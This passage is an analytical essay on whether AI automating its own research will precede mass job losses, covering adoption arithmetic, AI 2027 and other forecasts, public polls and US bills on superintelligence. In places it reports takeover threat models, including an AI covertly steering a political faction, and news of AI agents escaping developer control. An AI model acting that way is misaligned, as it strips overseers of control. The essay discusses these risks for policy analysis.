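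If mass displacement means the loss of a quarter of exposed jobs, and AI research is automated in five years, then research automation would come first only if AI adoption took more than 12 years to go from 10% to 90%. That is possible, since office computers took longer to spread. If AI adoption took 20 years, mass displacement would arrive after about eight years, roughly three years after research was automated.

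The share of jobs that employers eliminate matters as much as the speed of adoption, and it is harder to guess. If it were below a tenth, mass displacement would never happen, because even full adoption would eliminate less than 3% of jobs. The effect on unemployment also depends heavily on what displaced workers do next. Epoch AI's economic model, *GATE* (2025), can represent only two extremes: either they all move smoothly to other tasks, or they all leave the labour force for good. In the first case, unemployment doesn't rise at all. In the second, a great many people lose their livelihoods, but the official unemployment rate still hardly rises.

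The executives who answered the Atlanta Fed's survey expect slower losses than any row of the table implies. They forecast 0.7% fewer staff over three years, while in the slowest row AI would eliminate another 1% of jobs over the same period. The executives may be wrong, because they were describing their own firms and may not have considered new competitors with hardly any employees.

### How faster research would shorten adoption

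The table treats the two dates as independent, but better models would also be easier to adopt because they would make fewer mistakes and take less work to integrate into a company.

In the first row, research is automated after one year, when adoption has reached 16%. If the new models immediately moved employers from the eight-year curve to the two-year curve, the gap between the automation of research and 40% adoption would shrink from 2.3 years to about 0.6. If the new models took a year to make any difference to employers, perhaps because AI companies first had to collect the data that Reed describes, the gap would be 1.3 years.

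Faster adoption can change which comes first only if it starts before research is fully automated. It could start that early because partly automated research already improves the models on sale. In the third row, full research automation takes five years and mass displacement takes 6.5. If better models double the speed of adoption after two years, mass displacement takes 4.3 years instead. Job losses then come first, unless the same progress also brings full research automation forward by more than nine months.

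Better models could also do more jobs. If exposure rose from 30% to 60% and employers still cut a quarter of the exposed jobs, mass displacement would need only 20% adoption, which takes a year and a half even on the slow curve.

Slow adoption could also delay AI research. If chips are the main bottleneck, AI companies need a lot of revenue to buy more of them. Cunningham and colleagues warn that even minor obstacles to selling AI would then slow its progress. Some of that revenue would come from employers who use AI to replace staff. If clever researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, a company needs fewer customers to keep going, and AI research is more likely to be automated years before most employers change how they work.

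## What forecasters have predicted about the order

Most forecasters have given a date for either the automation of AI research or mass job losses, but not both, so readers usually have to work out the order by comparing forecasts from different people. The oldest dispute on the subject was about whether AI would visibly transform the economy before it became too powerful to control, and it hardly mentioned jobs.

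### Would economic growth give a warning?

In 2018 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, predicted that world output would double over a period of four years before it first doubled in a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, which everybody would notice because growth is normally about 3%. Christiano reasoned that before companies had incredibly powerful AI, they would have slightly worse AI that was already enormously valuable. Developers try to make AI useful, so he expected its usefulness to grow fairly smoothly.

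Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on alignment, expected economic growth to stay near 5% a year until superintelligent AI killed everyone. He thought a small change in design could produce a huge change in ability, as with humans, who differ only slightly from chimpanzees in their biology but can build spaceships, while chimpanzees haven't got a tenth of the way there. He also expected laws and institutions to stop weaker AI from having much effect. For example, if approval accounts for most of the wait for a new vaccine, designing it in an hour instead of a day barely shortens the wait. Christiano answered that evolution never selected chimpanzees for building technology, whereas developers deliberately try to make AI useful.

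In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, gave a reason to expect little warning even if AI improves gradually. He was concerned with the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. The abilities that speed up the economy may not be the ones that lead to this point, and each would take effect after its own delay. For example, AI has to be cheaper than human workers before it can replace them across the economy, but one AI that costs a million dollars a day to run might be enough to control a political faction from behind the scenes.

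His historical example was European colonialism. By 1700 European empires ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world growth didn't pick up much until around 1850. He warned against relying heavily on the analogy, and he accepted that the point of no return might also come after growth accelerated.

Even a gradual path could be short. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Tom Davidson predicted that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. He expected significantly superhuman AI within another year.

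By late 2026 AI had sped up research at Anthropic without much effect on growth or employment, which fits Kokotajlo's argument better than Christiano's. But a doubling of research speed at one company falls far short of a point of no return, so an economic boom could still come first. The boom would have to start very soon if AI matches human researchers in 2027, as some forecasters now expect, because output would take four years to double. A boom also wouldn't necessarily bring mass job losses, because output can rise a lot while people keep their jobs.

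### *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo went on to lead the AI Futures Project, which published a much more specific forecast in April 2025. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month story about a fictional American company that automates its own research. These are the events that matter most for the order:

| Date | AI research | Jobs and the public |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | AI makes algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast | Some people automate routine parts of their jobs |
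| Late 2026 | AI continues to speed up research | Turmoil for junior software engineers; 10,000 people protest in Washington |
| January 2027 | Algorithms improve two to three times as fast | |
| March 2027 | AI fully automates coding; algorithms improve four times as fast | |
| July 2027 | AI does most of the research | The company releases a cheap AI remote worker |
| September 2027 | An AI surpasses the best human researchers | |
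| Around the end of 2027 | Superintelligence | |
| About 2029 | | AI and robots do most of the economy's work |

The scenario therefore includes some disruption, mostly in software, before AI takes over research. Junior engineers struggle because AI can do everything a computer science degree teaches, while people who can manage teams of AI agents earn a lot. The cheap AI remote worker goes on sale only when AI already does most of the company's research. In *AI 2027*, research is going about ten times as fast by mid-2027. The last row of the table comes from Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario.

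Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that AI companies are trying to automate AI research before they automate, say, legal work, so he expects most people to be doing their jobs much as they do today when superintelligence arrives. According to Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, better researchers can also partly make up for a shortage of chips, but they don't ease the regulations or shorten the construction times that hold back the wider economy.

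Mass unemployment might not follow superintelligence immediately either. Kokotajlo expects the company to need robots and to hire millions of people at first to build robot factories. A superintelligence could watch an unskilled worker through a phone and explain where each part goes. He thinks the economy would then change about five times as fast as America's did during the Second World War. Demand for human labour could therefore rise briefly before it collapsed.

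### How the scenario compares with 2026

The scenario's predictions about jobs have held up reasonably well. Young programmers have struggled, while experienced ones have mostly done fine. Its revenue forecast was too low. It put the largest AI company's annualised revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

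Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on the things they could measure was about 65% as fast as AI 2027 had predicted. For instance, they had expected a score of 85% on a well-known coding benchmark by mid-2025, but the best model got 74.5%. At 65% of the predicted pace, the period from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They later raised their estimate of the pace to about 75% as more data came in.

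METR's findings about Anthropic then suggested that research was ahead of schedule. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimate that AI alone has made Anthropic's overall progress about 1.7 times as fast, which they say is five months ahead of the scenario. The figures in the table aren't directly comparable with 1.7, because they cover only algorithms. If algorithms and computing power each used to contribute half of progress, and AI speeds up only the algorithms:

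1.7 = 0.5 + 0.5 × speed-up in algorithms

The algorithms would then have to improve 2.4 times as fast. The scenario reaches that level in about January 2027, so this rough calculation suggests a lead of a couple of months. If the true speed-up is near the bottom of METR's range, there may be no lead.

### The authors' changes of mind

*AI 2027* has a slightly misleading title. Its authors chose 2027 as the single most likely year, but their median dates were later. Kokotajlo's median for the start of very rapid progress was 2028, and some of his co-authors' medians were in the early 2030s.

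Since then, their dates have moved later and then earlier again. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" was late 2029. An AI company has an automated coder when it would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. By April he had moved his median to mid-2028, partly because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). In August the group moved its dates only slightly earlier (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*).

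The METR report caused a much larger change in the forecasts in November. The forecasters now all think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. This is roughly Cotra's parity, except that the AI has to match an unusually good team of humans. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo had expected the fastest progress of the group, and even he had given a superhuman AI researcher only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

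They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. If they are right, AI could be able to do nearly every office job within months of reaching parity in research, though employers would still have to adopt it. Mass job losses would come before parity only if employers shed millions of workers during 2027, using AI that was not yet good enough to replace them all.

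### Extrapolating to the end of 2027

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate when the superhuman AI researcher would arrive:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the trend in staff's estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI does | Late 2027 |
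| Extend the growth in AI's usefulness for each point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of their full model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

Mowshowitz quotes a similar calculation by Benjamin Todd. If the trend in Anthropic's figures continues, Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could be close to automating all of it by the end of that year.

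This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the methods share much of their data. If METR overestimated the speed-up, or if Anthropic's staff exaggerate how much AI helps them, several of the dates are too early. The share of tasks that AI does is also likely to grow more slowly near the end, when only the hardest tasks are left. But most of these methods assume that AI won't speed up its own development any further, and if it does, their dates are too late.

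The full model gives the earliest date, but it had recently forecast poorly. In August even its most aggressive version, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason but reached no firm conclusion. They published quickly because they considered the subject urgent, and warned that their modelling might contain errors, though they thought errors were very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

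### Forecasts of early job losses

The best-known forecast of early job losses is Amodei's May 2025 warning about entry-level office jobs and unemployment of 10% to 20% within one to five years, or between mid-2026 and mid-2030. He repeated the warning about entry-level jobs in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he also wrote that AI might be only one or two years away from building its next generation by itself. He therefore expects automated research at least as early as the job losses.

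A darker scenario alarmed some readers in February 2026. As Euronews (2026) describes it, AI agents write all computer code by 2027 and handle research projects that last weeks. Displaced office workers move into manual trades and worse-paid jobs, which lowers wages there too. The United States enters a recession by mid-2027, and unemployment exceeds 10% by 2028.

Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, so reaching 10% would require about 10 million more unemployed Americans:

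(10% − 4%) × 170.5 million ≈ 10.2 million

That change would be extraordinary in about two years without a severe recession, so the scenario includes one. Falling wages reduce spending, so even people whose work AI can't do might lose their jobs. The scenario's assumptions about AI in 2027 are similar to those of *AI 2027*. The main difference is how soon employers respond. Even in this scenario, AI is doing long research projects well before unemployment reaches 10%.

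### Forecasts decades away

Formal panels of forecasters have given much later dates. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting world events, when AI would reach a very demanding milestone: outperforming professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the institute reported medians of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters, assuming it happens this century.

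We can't infer much about the order from these dates. The word "every" makes the answer depend on the occupation that is hardest for AI to master, whereas job losses in a few large occupations could raise unemployment by several points. AI research is also mainly non-physical, so AI has to master it by that date too. A forecaster could answer 2050 and, without contradiction, expect AI to take over AI research in 2030 and cause mass displacement in 2035. The panel also answered before METR reported its findings about Anthropic.

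### Anthropic's three scenarios for 2030

Other economists work out what different assumptions would imply instead of predicting a date. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Anthropic Institute, models the American economy until 2030. In the model, AI takes over some of the work in management, professional, sales and office jobs. The people it displaces look for work elsewhere, which takes time because a software engineer can't easily become an electrician.

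| Scenario | Output in 2030, compared with no AI | Effect on workers |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1.6% higher | Unemployment rises by 0.1 points |
| Substantial | 8.3% higher | Employment in exposed occupations falls by about 4% |
| Extreme | 32% higher | Nearly one in five workers in exposed occupations is unemployed |

Roughly 60% of American workers, or about 100 million people, have jobs of these kinds. In the substantial scenario, AI would therefore eliminate about 4 million of those jobs, but many of the workers affected would find other work. In the extreme scenario, nearly 20 million people would be unemployed, which is mass displacement, yet AI would be doing slightly less than half of today's cognitive work. Wages in exposed occupations would be 11.5% lower than without AI, while wages elsewhere would be 34% higher.

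Korinek and colleagues give no probabilities. They asked 10,980 American adults what they expected of AI and put the median answers into the model, which gave results close to the substantial scenario. Almost all the differences between the scenarios appear after 2027, so a calm labour market in 2026 is compatible with all three, including the one in which unemployment rises sharply.

The model can't show whether automated research would come first, because it leaves out some of the ways research and automation reinforce each other. In every scenario, faster research adds well under 1% to labour productivity by 2030, which Korinek and colleagues think is probably too low. If AI research reached parity in 2027, just as the scenarios begin to diverge, the extreme scenario would become more likely.

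### Were forecasters wrong about jobs in the same way?

Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what had happened by October 2026. Nearly everyone had expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Superforecasters and the public underestimated the pace most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Developments they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

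| Forecast | Who made it | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a coding test | Todd | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software tasks AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
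| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic than most about the two tests in the table, but his forecasts were still far too low. This was partly because he was unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often predicted something between the old trend and the new one. Revenue is the only forecast he thinks may have been too optimistic. His median forecast for the leading AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, though he still expected the result to fall within his range.

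Although other forecasts were too low, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts for 2025 were mostly quite good. Respondents expected AI to score 40% on FrontierMath, and it scored 40.7%. They expected 60% on a test of simple computer use, and it scored 72.6%. Their worst miss was on a hacking benchmark, where they underestimated the score by 20 percentage points. Progress may be easier to forecast one year ahead than over longer periods.

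Experts don't always beat superforecasters either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared 169 participants' forecasts from 2022 with the results by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall on 38 questions. But the questions covered climate change, nuclear war and pandemics as well as AI, so this result doesn't contradict Todd's finding.

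Forecasters did not make the same mistake about jobs. Todd reports that most of them, including him, correctly expected no large effects on employment or output by now. The well-known mistakes about jobs overestimated AI's effect. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, has admitted that he was wrong about AI replacing radiologists (Bolt, 2026, *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do*). The earliest date in Amodei's range has also passed without a surge in unemployment.

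Better AI has therefore led to fewer job losses than a simple extrapolation would suggest. Slow adoption can't be the whole explanation, because AI companies' revenue and the use of AI at work both grew faster than forecasters expected. Employers have mostly kept their staff while adopting AI, which makes it somewhat more likely that AI will reach parity in AI research before it causes mass displacement.

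People who expect few job losses have been right so far, but that is weak evidence that they will keep being right. Predicting no large effect within 18 months was fairly safe, and it would have been right whether the losses were two years away or twenty. The late dates from formal panels also deserve some scepticism, because superforecasters have consistently underestimated AI's abilities. If they are also underestimating AI at office work, it may be able to replace most office workers much earlier than 2047.

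### The forecasts side by side

The table adds forecasts from earlier sections. "None" means that the forecaster gave no date or did not address the order.

| Forecaster | Automation of AI research | Jobs | Implied order |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* (April 2025) | AI surpasses the best researchers in September 2027 | AI does most of the economy's work by about 2029 | Research first |
| Lifland and colleagues (November 2026) | Parity, probably in 2027 | 35% to 65% chance of AI able to do all office work before 2028; no date for job losses | Research first, unless employers cut jobs very early |
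| Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz (November 2026) | Possibly near-full by the end of 2027 | No date, but little unemployment in his main scenario | Research first |
| Clark (May 2026) | 60% chance by the end of 2028 that AI can train its successor unaided | None | None |
| Cotra (April 2026) | Parity around 2030 | None | None |
| Amodei (May 2025 and January 2026) | AI might build its successor unaided in 2027 or early 2028 | Unemployment of 10% to 20% between 2026 and 2030 | Either, possibly close together |
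| Scenario described by Euronews (February 2026) | AI does research projects lasting weeks by 2027; no date for parity | Unemployment above 10% by 2028 | Partial research automation first; unclear for parity |
| Erdil and Barnett (2025) | After broad automation of ordinary work | Waves of losses over years or decades | Jobs first |
| Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) | None | Decades | Probably research first |
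| Forecasting Research Institute's panel (June 2026) | No separate date | AI outdoes professionals in all mainly non-physical work in 2047 or 2050 | None |
| Korinek and colleagues (September 2026) | None | By 2030, anything from almost no effect to mass displacement | None |

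## Whether political reaction waits for job losses

The order of the two events matters for politics mainly if voters and politicians wait for mass job losses before they act. So far they haven't waited. In the autumn of 2026, with American unemployment close to 4%, most adults thought AI was developing too fast, and members of Congress had proposed making some AI research a crime. It is less clear that this reaction can slow the research without layoffs to strengthen it.

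### Fear rose while unemployment fell

Americans have become more worried about AI and jobs over the past year or so. A March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll found that 70% expected AI to reduce job opportunities (Quinnipiac University, 2026) and 30% feared for their own job (Government Technology, *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?*). Gallup polls found similar increases (*Americans Cool Toward AI*, 2026; Saad, 2026, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*).

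| Belief | 2025 | 2026 | Pollster |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will reduce job opportunities | 56% | 70% | Quinnipiac |
| AI will reduce the number of US jobs within ten years | 73% | 79% | Gallup |
| AI will make my own job obsolete | 21% | 30% | Quinnipiac |
| Technology could make my own job obsolete | 20% | 27% | Gallup |

The unemployment rate can't explain these increases, because it fell by half a point in the year to November. Weaker hiring may explain some of them. Among adults under 30, who have had the most trouble getting hired in exposed occupations, the share expecting AI to reduce jobs rose from 62% to 75%. But the share also rose from 75% to 84% among people aged 45 to 59, and experienced workers have seen no comparable fall in employment.

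Most people seem to expect AI to eliminate other people's jobs rather than their own. In most of its workplace surveys between 2023 and early 2026, Gallup found that about 3% to 4% of workers thought new technology was very likely to eliminate their own job within five years.

A few office workers have already left office work. SmarterArticles describes newspaper interviews with a software engineer who joined the police and a Toronto marketing specialist who now runs a window and door repair business. Nobody knows how many have done this. In a survey of more than 3,000 North American professionals in late 2025, over 60% said they would consider a skilled trade, but considering one requires no commitment. People who leave before being laid off don't appear in the layoff figures, though they may feel that AI ended their careers.

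### Jobs are only one reason to want AI slowed

In late September, the AP-NORC Center polled 2,140 adults and found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Only 8% thought it was too slow. The question didn't cover their reasons. About eight in ten wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority, and about as many wanted it to make protecting workers one. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders 2026) quotes a Minnesota truck driver whose main worry was that self-driving trucks would take his job.

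Other people worry more about survival. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), also from September, found that 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten humanity, though only 38% were very concerned. Thirty percent said AI companies should stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and another 47% said the companies should slow down. About 86% supported independent safety standards even if these slowed development.

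The September polls followed a summer of news about AI agents escaping their developers' control, which may have raised some of these numbers. But the wish for slower AI predates that news. A Fox News poll published by May found that six in ten registered voters thought the use of AI was moving too quickly, and the share of Americans who told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives hardly changed between March and September.

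Many people also object to AI because of how it affects their neighbourhood. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 65% opposed an AI datacentre in their community, mainly because of electricity costs, water use and noise, according to The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026).

These opinions may matter in elections. Gizmodo mentions a poll in which voters called AI a more important issue than guns, climate change or abortion. But neither party has a clear reason to act on them, since 39% of adults told AP-NORC that they trusted neither party to handle AI well.

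### Bills aimed at research

The strongest proposals to limit AI research mostly don't mention jobs. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. The press release *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* gives their reasons as AI agents that escaped human control, hacking, and the danger of new biological weapons. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, contains no measures for workers.

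Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence would directly restrict the automation of AI research. Nobody could develop, fund or use a system with any of six "precursor" traits, the first of which is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research (Reason, *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI*, 2026). The sponsors have said that today's models can already automate research to build smarter AI, so by their own account the bill would ban models that companies are using now. It has little chance in the current Congress, which Republicans control. Lawmakers have struggled to agree even on much weaker rules (Cappelletti, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026).

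On 6 November, the day after METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast as before, Casar posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement). He later proposed a "skinny bill" that would deal only with RSI and might attract Republicans. His reason was again control. This is a small piece of evidence that a published measurement can prompt a politician to act on research automation before it has put many people out of work. Cotra had argued that official information could do this when rumours couldn't. But METR needed Anthropic's cooperation to get the data, and a company that expected a ban to follow might not cooperate again.

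Two other bills concern research. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make the companies liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes these measures, none of which deals with employment. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would only track how far AI is improving itself. According to Rep. Whitesides's office, it responds to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development.

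In September, company leaders called for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. Cappelletti names Amodei among those who disagree with President Trump about government oversight. Amodei has given the best-known warning about unemployment, but Ortutay and Sanders link the calls for a slowdown to the risk of losing control of AI. Trump opposes a slowdown because he thinks China would gain an advantage.

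Job fears have played some part in the push for limits on AI research. When Bernie Sanders earlier called for a pause, he asked what would happen "when people have no jobs", as Bowden reports in *Bernie Sanders calls for pause in AI development*. When he presented a bill on datacentre construction, he quoted technology leaders who expected AI to replace most jobs. His *Wall Street Journal* article *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear* lists jobs first among the things AI destroys and the human race last, qualified by "maybe". Job fears helped him build an audience before loss of control became his main argument for a ban.

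Casar has addressed jobs and control in separate bills. In August he introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, which would tax AI companies to pay for public jobs in areas such as construction and child care. The tax rate would rise with unemployment, according to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). Two large unions support the bill.

| Proposal | Main stated concern | Likely effect on frontier research |
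|---|---|---|
| AI Tax and Work Protection Act | Jobs | Small and indirect |
| Bernie Sanders's bill on datacentre construction | Jobs among others | Slows it by limiting computing power |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Loss of control | Stops much of it |
| Casar's "skinny bill" | Loss of control | Stops or slows its automation |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Dangerous models | Could slow it, mostly after 18 months |
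| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | Lack of measurement | None by itself |

### What earlier job losses did to votes

None of these bills has become law, so legislators may propose bills out of fear of job losses but lack the votes to pass them until the losses happen. Research on earlier job losses gives some idea of how much actual losses shift votes.

In *Importing Political Polarization?* (2020), the economists Autor, Dorn, Hanson and Majlesi compared parts of the United States whose industries faced a lot of new competition from China with parts that faced little. Changes in American demand can also raise imports, so they used China's sales to other rich countries to isolate the effect of China's own growth. The places hit hardest became more likely to elect Republicans to Congress and less likely to elect moderate Democrats. In a separate note, the same economists estimated that Hillary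 Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin in the 2016 presidential election if Chinese competition had grown half as much. Donald Trump won each of these states by less than one percentage point, so a modest effect was enough to change the result.

Frey, Berger and Chen reached a similar result for industrial robots in *Political Machinery* (2018). They found that Trump did better in areas more exposed to robots, even after accounting for trade, and estimated that the same three states would have gone to Clinton if exposure to robots hadn't increased in the years just before the election. In western Europe, Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021) found more support for the radical right among people whose background made them more vulnerable to robots.

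These political effects came from fairly small job losses. Acemoglu and Restrepo's research suggests that robots had eliminated about 400,000 American jobs by 2007, and a common estimate is that Chinese competition eliminated 2 to 2.4 million between 1999 and 2011. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* uses a threshold of a two-point rise in unemployment, which may be too high, since it would take about 3.4 million job losses today. AI may already have displaced about as many people as robots had by 2007. However, factory closures hit particular towns, several of them in swing states, while AI's effects so far are spread thinly across young office workers.

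The reaction to these earlier losses was also slow, and it was often directed at something other than their cause. China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, but the United States didn't impose broad tariffs on Chinese goods until 2018. Voters in areas with many robots turned to a candidate who talked about trade and immigration, and nobody restricted robots. Workers who lose their jobs to AI could likewise support politicians who want to restrict something else. But they would probably blame AI more readily than earlier workers blamed robots, since 79% of Americans already expect AI to reduce the number of jobs.

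Some direct evidence suggests that fear of job loss has less political effect than job loss itself. In three survey experiments for *No Rage Against the Machines* (2019), the political scientist Baobao Zhang told American workers about the present and future effects of automation. The workers came to believe that automation threatened American jobs, but they didn't change their views on welfare, immigration or trade. However, reading a few paragraphs is a much weaker experience than three years of news about AI, and Zhang didn't measure whether workers wanted to slow the technology itself, as many Americans now say they do.

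Actual job losses can change elections. This research doesn't rule out that the fear of losing jobs can too, and the 2026 polls give politicians more reason to act early than they had with robots or Chinese imports.

### Could a job backlash produce a law in time?

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed the draft on 1 January 2027, they would begin in July 2028. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and Lifland and colleagues think AI will probably reach parity in AI research in 2027. At the pace METR measured at Anthropic, a company would make as much progress in those 18 months as previously took about three years.

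If Congress acts only once job losses persuade it to, the schedule is even tighter. Suppose Congress needs a year to pass a law after the losses are obvious, which is quick for a contested bill, and the law takes effect 18 months later. The table gives the latest possible date for each step, counting back from several forecasts.

| Forecast for research | Law must pass by | Job losses must be obvious by |
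|---|---|---|
| Parity at the end of 2027 (Lifland and colleagues) | Mid-2026 | Mid-2025 |
| AI trains its successor unaided by the end of 2028 (Clark) | Mid-2027 | Mid-2026 |
| Parity in early 2030 (Cotra) | Mid-2028 | Mid-2027 |
| 99% automation in early 2032 (Kwa's model) | Mid-2030 | Mid-2029 |

In the first two rows, the deadline for job losses has already passed. In the third, unemployment would have to rise sharply within months, which looks very unlikely after a November rate of 4.0%. Only in the last row is there much time for a backlash over job losses. A law prompted by fear or by an accident has a year longer in this example, but it would still come too late if parity arrives in 2027.

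Governments can act much faster in an emergency. In March 2020, Congress passed about $2 trillion of pandemic relief within weeks of the first shutdowns. But that law mostly gave money to households and businesses, which is easier than inspecting AI research. A new agency has to hire people who understand the models before it can do much.

The design of a law also determines who benefits from delays in implementing it. Under the SAFE AI Act, companies could mostly carry on until the rules took effect. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, advanced development would stop until the new department was running, so a slow start would lengthen the pause. The second design suits a fast-moving technology better if the aim is to gain time in the alignment window. But it also gives opponents a strong reason to block the bill, because a badly run department could prolong the pause for years.

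### Protecting workers or slowing research

Even a quick and angry reaction to job losses might not restrict AI research. Retraining, unemployment insurance and public jobs help people after AI has displaced them. Limits on replacing staff with AI keep people employed longer, though Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs* warns that they could prevent useful productivity gains and leave workers exposed to foreign competitors that use more AI.

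Casar's tax wouldn't slow research much either. It would be based on the AI that companies sell, so it would take some of the revenue that pays for chips, but it wouldn't cover a company's own researchers using its models. By making sales less profitable, the tax could give the company slightly more reason to use its chips for research.

If AI reaches parity with human researchers before it causes mass job losses, the pressure for action will have to come from accidents, measurements like METR's and warnings by insiders. Those concerns lead to proposals for limits on AI research, such as the bills of 2026. The limits would have support in the polls, but perhaps nobody would push for them as hard as people who had lost their livelihoods. They would also face resistance from a president who worries more about China.

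Sudden mass job losses while people still do most of the research would produce far more political pressure, but most of it would probably go towards income support first, as in 2020. The pressure could still lead to limits on research if politicians had already persuaded voters that the two problems had the same cause. Bernie Sanders has been trying to do this, and his bills would give an angry Congress something to pass. If voters hadn't been persuaded, unions would be more likely to ask for Casar's public jobs than for a ban on self-improving AI.

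Governments are least likely to limit AI research if job losses come slowly, unless something else prompts them to. During the first of Leicht's two phases, most people who lost their jobs could still find others, so retraining and wage insurance would seem a reasonable response. Individual professions might also win rules that protect them from AI. A government could spend years on such measures while AI companies automated their research.

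Restrictions on datacentres could slow AI research by reducing the computing power available for experiments, whether a county refuses planning permission because of noise or out of fear for jobs or human survival. However, companies can often build elsewhere.
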